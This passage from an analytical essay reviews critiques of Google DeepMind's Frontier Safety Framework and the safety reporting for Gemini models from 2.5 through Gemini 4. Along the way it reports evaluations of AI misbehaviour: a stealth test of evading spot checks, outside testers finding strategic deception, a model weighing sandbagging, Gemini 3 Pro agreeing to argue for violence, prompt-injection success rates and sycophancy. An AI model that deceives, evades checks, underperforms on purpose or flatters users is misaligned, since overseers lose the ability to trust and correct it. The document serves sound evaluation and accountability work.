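In the third row, odds of 50 to 50 equal 1. Multiplying by 3.57 gives odds of 3.57, which convert to a probability of 3.57 / 4.57, or 78%. The same published ratio could describe a chatbot that sways one extra person in forty or one that sways more than one extra person in four. Mowshowitz exaggerated a little when he wrote that Google was "not telling us anything", because the ratio shows that the chatbot beat the flashcards. But he was right that it doesn't show the size of the effect, and he pointed out that the earlier paper behind the method included its baselines.

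Google also reports no statistically significant difference in efficacy between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mowshowitz replied that if such a large gap between the models isn't significant, the study was too small to rely on. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a follow-up study from the research group FAR.AI. They note that the average odds of belief change roughly doubled between the two models, with very wide error bars. For example, if 10 of 210 people changed sides after talking to the old model and 20 of 210 did after talking to the new one, the rate would double, but a standard test would fall just short of significance (p ≈ 0.06). Such a result would be weak evidence that the new model is more persuasive and would provide no evidence that the two are equal.

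One of his less convincing objections is that Google changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much the "dirty tricks" added to ordinary persuasion. He understated the problem by describing the comparison group as talking to a neutral chatbot, which was the set-up in the propensity test. But someone misusing the model would also use everything together, so the combined effect is what matters for a misuse threshold. His objection about realism is stronger, because people who know they are in an experiment and talk to a chatbot once are a poor stand-in for people who have relied on an AI adviser for months.

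### Do missing numbers mean bad numbers?

Mowshowitz presumed that Google withheld the propensity figures because they would look worse than a refusal to share them, so "the actual numbers must be pretty bad". This assumes that a company with a good number will want to publish it, which is reasonable when publishing has no downside. But Google's lawyers might object to any figure for how often its product manipulates people, even a low one. Google also disclosed things that a company trying to hide bad news would have left out, including that manipulation had become more frequent. His conclusion is a guess if it rests only on the missing figures.

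Later evidence suggests that it was a decent guess. Kowal and colleagues instructed models to persuade people of clearly harmful things, such as committing violence or abusing children. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all of these requests, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and less than 10% for the OpenAI and Anthropic models released around the same time. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell to 75% with a plainer prompt, and to about 25% at its high reasoning setting. The study measured whether models would agree to argue for something terrible, whereas the number Google withheld concerned the use of manipulative techniques in conversation. Still, the study shows that Gemini 3 Pro had a serious weakness close to the one Google had measured, and nobody could have learned how serious it was from Google's report.

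The argument is weaker for the missing flashcard baseline. Either a very low or a very high baseline would have made Google look good, because in both cases the chatbot would add only a few percentage points. Google might have been hiding an unfavorable figure between the two, or it might just have reported the statistic it had chosen for the study.

### Machine learning R&D and misalignment

Mowshowitz considered ML R&D the most important area, and here he simply believed Google. Google tested Gemini 3 Pro on RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks that each take a human expert several hours, leaving out the two that need internet access. It scored about twice as high as the 2.5 models on two tasks and about the same on the rest, so its overall score was well below the alert threshold.

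Mowshowitz was impressed that the model "had two hours to match what a human did in eight". But it had 16 attempts of two hours each, and on four of the five tasks Google estimated the best score from 16 attempts, so the fair comparison is between eight hours of human work and 32 hours of the model's. This makes the result less impressive and, if anything, supports his relaxed view.

Google used the same benchmark to rule out the other ML R&D threshold, which is about whether a model has already sped up AI progress. Version 3 lets the company use evidence about its own research speed, which would be more direct, but the report contains none.

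Google's misalignment tests covered situational awareness (whether a model can work out and use the details of its own set-up) and stealth (whether it can get around basic oversight). In one stealth test, the model acts as a customer support agent and can finish faster by breaking rules if it works out how the spot checks operate. Gemini 3 Pro passed three of eleven awareness tests and one of four stealth tests.

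Mowshowitz didn't find these scores scary, but he thought the section had the wrong name, because stealth and awareness make a misaligned model more dangerous but don't show whether a model is misaligned. Outside testers reported "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances", and Google replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model wasn't stealthy or aware enough. Mowshowitz agreed that there was no catastrophic risk yet, but not for that reason, since he would expect a highly capable and badly misaligned model to cause serious trouble even if it were bad at hiding.

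The tests also depend on the model not underperforming on purpose. Google looked for this and found no examples, though it found transcripts in which the model recognised that it was in an artificial environment. In one stealth test, the model considered whether to "sandbag" (deliberately underperform) and then continued with its secret task. Google deserves credit for publishing these transcripts.

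Google summarises outside testing in every risk area but names only the laboratory that ran the biology trial. It refers to "third party evaluator(s)", so readers can't tell how many there were. Mowshowitz complained about the lack of third-party reports. Google says the testers chose their own methods, which is reassuring, but readers can't check its summaries against what the testers wrote.

### How the text scores against other companies' frameworks

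*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 study of twelve companies, gives Google DeepMind an overall score of 20%. Google DeepMind ranks fifth, just above the median of 18% and well behind Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%). The researchers almost certainly graded version 3.0, because they credit Google with covering harmful manipulation and quote a phrase about safety cases that Google reworded in version 3.1.

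Google was the only company to cover all four risk areas the researchers suggested, which supports Mowshowitz's praise. Its weakest score was 12% for governance, third from the bottom, and the researchers also marked it down for discretionary phrasing. Mowshowitz's main objections to version 2 were similar.

The absolute scores mean less than the ranking. The researchers took their 65 criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and a company that adopted the best practice of every rival would still score only 54%. They graded what companies promise in their frameworks, not whether the promises are good or the companies keep them. That helps explain why Meta, whose framework Mowshowitz thought committed it to almost nothing, scored one point higher than Google. It also means Google got no credit for work it describes elsewhere, such as its estimates in the Gemini 3 Pro report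 of the cost of each stage of more than ten major cyber attacks.

### What version 3.1 fixes

The biggest change in version 3.1, from April 2026, is to how the framework handles misalignment. In version 3, the levels for deceptive models were only illustrative, and Google DeepMind had no criteria for how much risk to accept. Under version 3.1, once a model reaches the first of those levels, the company will regularly assess its risks, including those from high-risk internal use. It may also consider the model's alignment as well as its abilities in these assessments, which partly addresses Mowshowitz's objection.

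But Google has also moved this level down a tier. Version 3 used almost word for word the same definition for a CCL, and it now defines a Tracked Capability Level, the tier for harm that is "significant but not severe". Google has also removed version 3's second level, which covered models that could undermine control even while Google monitored their reasoning.

CBRN also has a new lower tier, which might catch a model like Gemini 3 Pro that improves without triggering the main alert. How much the tier helps depends on the difference between "significant" and "severe" harm. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that Google doesn't explain this difference.

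Version 3.1, however, gives Google more freedom to move alert thresholds. Under version 3, if a model set off an alert but was still far from the CCL, Google might add more tests. Under version 3.1, it may update the alert threshold instead, and it doesn't have to publish the old and new values. The disclosure section is essentially unchanged, so Google still doesn't have to publish baselines, propensity rates or the names of its outside testers.

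## Gemini releases with late, thin or missing safety reports

Google published Gemini 3 Pro's framework report when it released the model, but it hasn't always done so. The best-known exception is Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, seven weeks after version 2 of the framework. It had no model card for the first three weeks.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's launch post, *Gemini 2.5*, called the new model the company's most intelligent yet. The model's safety documents came out in stages.

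| Date in 2025 | Event | Days after release |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled "experimental" | 0 |
| 2 April | Google tells Fortune that a safety report and model cards are "forthcoming" | 8 |
| 9 April | Fortune reports that Google still hasn't published a model card | 15 |
| 16 April | Google publishes a six-page model card | 22 |
| 28 April | Google mentions outside testers | 34 |
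| June | Google publishes the full technical report, about 70 pages long | At least 68 |

A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before releasing it, including with "assurance evaluations". If so, Google had results in March and could have published at least a summary. OpenAI had also published the safety card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch.

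In *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA* (state of the art), Mowshowitz recommended the model to anyone who mainly wanted reasoning, but he was "highly disappointed in Google" for not documenting it properly. He thought this problem, which Gemini 2.0 also had, mattered more now that Google was so clearly ahead.

Two other commentators Mowshowitz quoted disagreed about how much Google's silence mattered. Peter Wildeford thought it wasn't concerning yet but set a bad norm, while Thomas Woodside thought it was already concerning. Anthropic had measured a 2.1-fold uplift from its own model on a biology test, and put the limit of acceptable risk at 2.8-fold. Woodside argued that if Google had a similar limit, Gemini 2.5 might already be over it. Mowshowitz agreed with Woodside, saying the problem was that he didn't know whether the model was a problem now.

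Woodside's scenario was hypothetical, and Google later reported that the model hadn't reached any CCL, but nobody outside the company could have known that in March.

Mowshowitz blamed "operational incompetence" rather than a cover-up, and wrote that Google shares little about its products in general. By November he was less charitable, and presumed that the manipulation figures missing from the Gemini 3 Pro report were bad. His earlier explanation could also explain why they were missing.

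### Did Google break a promise?

Fortune's headline called the missing card an apparent violation of Google's promises to the US government and international bodies. Sixty UK lawmakers later signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its word. PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information* claims that Google "effectively ignored" two of the Seoul commitments, to assess risks before deployment and to explain what part outsiders play.

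Google denied breaking any commitment. It has a fair defence on risk assessment, because the commitment is to assess the risks and Google says it did. Google was slow to mention outside testers, taking 34 days, but Stein-Perlman argued that the Seoul commitments set no date for publishing anything. That makes it hard to show that Google broke them.

The critics have a better case under the White House commitments, whose preamble lists publishing the results among the steps to take before a release. The commitments also covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether the "current industry frontier" refers to July 2023 or March 2025. The model led the main ranking on Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, by 40 Elo points, which means voters would prefer it to the runner-up about 56% of the time.

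Google's labels for the model, "experimental" at first and "preview" later, only partly justify holding back a full report until the finished product. Google replaced the model with new versions in May and June, so a long report written in March would soon have been out of date, but a six-page card is easy to update. The labels also didn't change how much the model could help someone with a cyber attack. The March release was open to anyone through Google AI Studio, and Google's Logan Kilpatrick announced that the model would be the first experimental one with higher usage limits and billing. Mowshowitz acknowledged the label but called this "a rather widespread release".

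### What the June report contained

Mowshowitz reviewed the full technical report and the latest preview in June. His main impression was that Google cared much more about avoiding embarrassment than about frontier safety. For example, its content rules put medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus in the same category as hate speech and sexually explicit material.

This is weak evidence about Google's priorities. Bad medical advice can hurt people, and a list of forbidden content doesn't rank the items by how much the company worries about them. Google also published unflattering results on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email. A company concerned only with its image would probably have left those results out. Mowshowitz pointed to success rates of 4.2%, 30% and 60%, and thought even the lowest was too high for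 a model that will have access to people's inboxes. An attacker who sent 20 such emails, each with an independent 4.2% chance of working, would succeed at least once about 58% of the time (1 − 0.958^20 ≈ 0.58).

More seriously, the frontier tests showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to the first cyber uplift CCL, and Google thought that further versions of 2.5 might reach it. Google was therefore adding tests and speeding up its work on safeguards. This is roughly how the framework is meant to work, with an early alert prompting the company to respond. Publishing these results in March would have given Google evidence that the framework was working, so the delay fits Mowshowitz's theory of incompetence better than a theory of concealment.

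Google was partly reassured about CBRN risks because many of the model's answers were already available from Gemini 2.0. Mowshowitz worried that this reasoning could be repeated indefinitely, with each model looking safe compared with the last while the scores kept rising. Version 3 of the framework later addressed this, at least in its text, by measuring uplift against a world without generative AI.

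Google said the model probably couldn't double the pace of AI development. Mowshowitz appreciated the candour. He would have been surprised if the model could do this yet, but wondered whether Gemini 3 would be able to. Gemini 3 did not reach that level in Google's tests.

He also expected Google to move the goalposts as scores rose, and hoped he was wrong. Three months later, version 3 of the framework dropped the numbers from two thresholds, and the CBRN alert threshold seems to have changed by the time Google tested Gemini 3 Pro. Outsiders can't tell whether the new thresholds are more lenient.

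### Gemini 3 Deep Think

Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini uses much more computation on a question, following several lines of thought in parallel. Google had treated earlier versions as needing their own safety work. It published a separate *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, it also held back the new Deep Think for more safety testing when it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025.

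In February 2026 Google released a major upgrade, which Mowshowitz calls V2, to subscribers of its most expensive plan and to selected API users. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, more than twice Gemini 3 Pro's score. Google published no safety results with the upgrade.

Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, asked whether he had missed the system card. He pointed out that companies have little reason to disclose risks if those that publish nothing face no consequences. Mowshowitz's own reviews illustrate the problem, since he could make most of his complaints about Gemini 3 Pro only because Google had published a report.

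Google corrected its first explanation. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the company then said it didn't think V2's extra capability triggered any requirements under the framework, but it had run additional safety tests anyway and would share them soon. Mowshowitz was glad about the tests, but called both the delay and the attempt to say they weren't required "unacceptable". He wrote that people should be praising Anthropic and OpenAI for doing better, even where those companies had fallen short.

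Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics were missing the point. He argued that a model's ability now depends on how much computation it uses to answer, which was much less true around 2023, when companies wrote most of their safety frameworks. In his view, anyone willing to build a scaffold (software that runs a model many times and combines the results) could already get abilities well beyond Deep Think's. So he wanted companies to test each model as a determined user might run it, for instance with $1,000 of computation and a very good scaffold. Releasing Deep Think would then change little except to give casual users a good scaffold.

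Mowshowitz answered this when he, like others, still thought that V2 was Gemini 3 Pro with a better scaffold. He argued that if outsiders could build a scaffold as good as Google's, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with a similar one at the original release, and other companies should do the same for their models. If Google's scaffold was appreciably better, it needed its own tests. He also thought Brown was too quick to dismiss convenience. Much of the difficulty in using $1,000 of computation well is working out how, and a product that removes this difficulty gives a malicious user a real advantage.

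Mowshowitz and Brown agree on more than it seems, since both want companies to test models with a lot of computation. By that standard, Google's tests of Gemini 3 Pro were at least a start, because Google gave the model 75 attempts at each hacking challenge. Brown's proposal would make a separate report on each new mode less necessary, but only if the company had already tested the underlying model with a lot of computation.

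Google couldn't have relied on the Gemini 3 Pro tests for V2, because V2 turned out to run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a new model that Google hadn't yet released. This undercuts the defence that V2 was only an old model thinking for longer. Google gave some customers access to a new frontier model, in its most powerful form, before publishing any safety results for it.

According to Mowshowitz, Google concludes in its later safety documents that V2 looks no more dangerous than ordinary 3.1 Pro after accounting for its added cost. This is somewhat reassuring about attackers on a budget, but less so about well-funded ones, who care more about the system's best performance than the cost of each answer.

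### Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro itself shortly afterwards, this time with a model card. Mowshowitz found the card thin because Google had run the framework's tests but only briefly summarized the results. The model crossed no alert thresholds that Gemini 3 Pro hadn't. It improved on the ML R&D and misalignment tests, with some impressive results, but Google judged it too inconsistent to reach the next level.

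Mowshowitz called this "way better than nothing" but still "rather unacceptable", and "a very poor precedent" for a real candidate for the frontier. Outside benchmarks support that description of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led the Artificial Analysis index by three points and LiveBench by 3.6.

A summary may be enough when a model is far below every threshold, but it doesn't suit a finding of "too inconsistent", which depends on how inconsistent the model is and how many attempts it gets. A model that completes a task 30% of the time will complete it at least once in ten independent attempts about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97). If the user can tell which attempt worked, the inconsistency hardly matters. Brown's point about computation applies more directly here than it did to Deep Think. Google may have allowed for this in its tests, but readers can't tell without the number of attempts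 and the success rates.

### The Flash models

Flash models are the faster and usually cheaper Gemini models. Google has sometimes cited its tests of another model to cover them. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on the results for Gemini 3 Pro, on the grounds that the Flash model is less capable and so unlikely to reach any CCL. This is sensible, because repeating all the tests on a weaker model would probably teach Google little.

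That argument depends on the Flash model being weaker, which became less clear with Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026. On Google's figures, it beat Gemini 3.1 Pro at several coding and agentic tasks (those in which a model takes many steps by itself). On the Artificial Analysis index, it was slightly behind, at 55.3 against 57.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Gemini 3.5 Flash Looks Good For How Fast It Is*, thought it was probably the best model at its speed, but saw no reason to choose it over Anthropic's or OpenAI's best models when speed didn't matter. He also noted that it did catastrophically badly on a test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

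Google published model cards for this model and its successors. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* both include automated tests of ordinary content safety, with a warning that the scores aren't directly comparable with those in earlier cards because Google had changed the tests. Each card compares the new model with an older one, but readers can't use the scores to track a longer trend across cards.

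The later model cards rely partly on earlier ones. In *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, Google DeepMind writes that it has recently strengthened its frontier safety mitigations, and refers readers to the 3.6 card for acceptable uses and more on the model's limitations. For its frontier assessment, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* refers to the company's evaluation of 3.7 Flash under the April 2026 framework. Relying on the previous model's evaluation is reasonable if the two models are close in ability. It would be less reasonable if Google kept using the same evaluation over several releases, since small improvements add up.

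### Gemini 4

Google released its next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, in stages. It gave the model to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*) and opened it to everyone on 13 October, the date of *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a post on the model's safety, came out the same day.

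Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, dated October 2026, is long, with about ten pages in its chapter on CBRN risks alone, compared with six for the whole of the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card. The chapter covers how an attack might work, the model's standing against both the CCL and the new lower tier, independent outside testing, and whether the model noticed it was being tested or underperformed on purpose. It is much broader in scope than the summary Google gave for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

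Mowshowitz devoted a post to Argon's model and safety cards shortly before Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October. Carbon went first to selected cyber defenders, and Google said a broad release would follow once it had gathered feedback and improved the guardrails, according to Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*. The next day, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #192* that Carbon looked like a large leap over Argon and "largely invalidates" his review, though the review could still be a starting point for assessing the new model. He also mocked Google for announcing a model that most people couldn't use yet.

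The wait has some merit as a safety measure, because it gives a company time to fix safeguards and finish its paperwork before the public gets access. Carbon became generally available on 10 November, the date of Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026), so both Gemini 4 models spent 13 days with selected users first. By contrast, the public had Gemini 2.5 Pro for 22 days before Google published a model card.

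The faster pace also makes delays matter more. Google announced Carbon 15 days after Argon's general release, and by 3 December *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had an item on another Google model, Neon. If Google had taken 22 days to publish a card for Argon, it would have announced the model's successor first.
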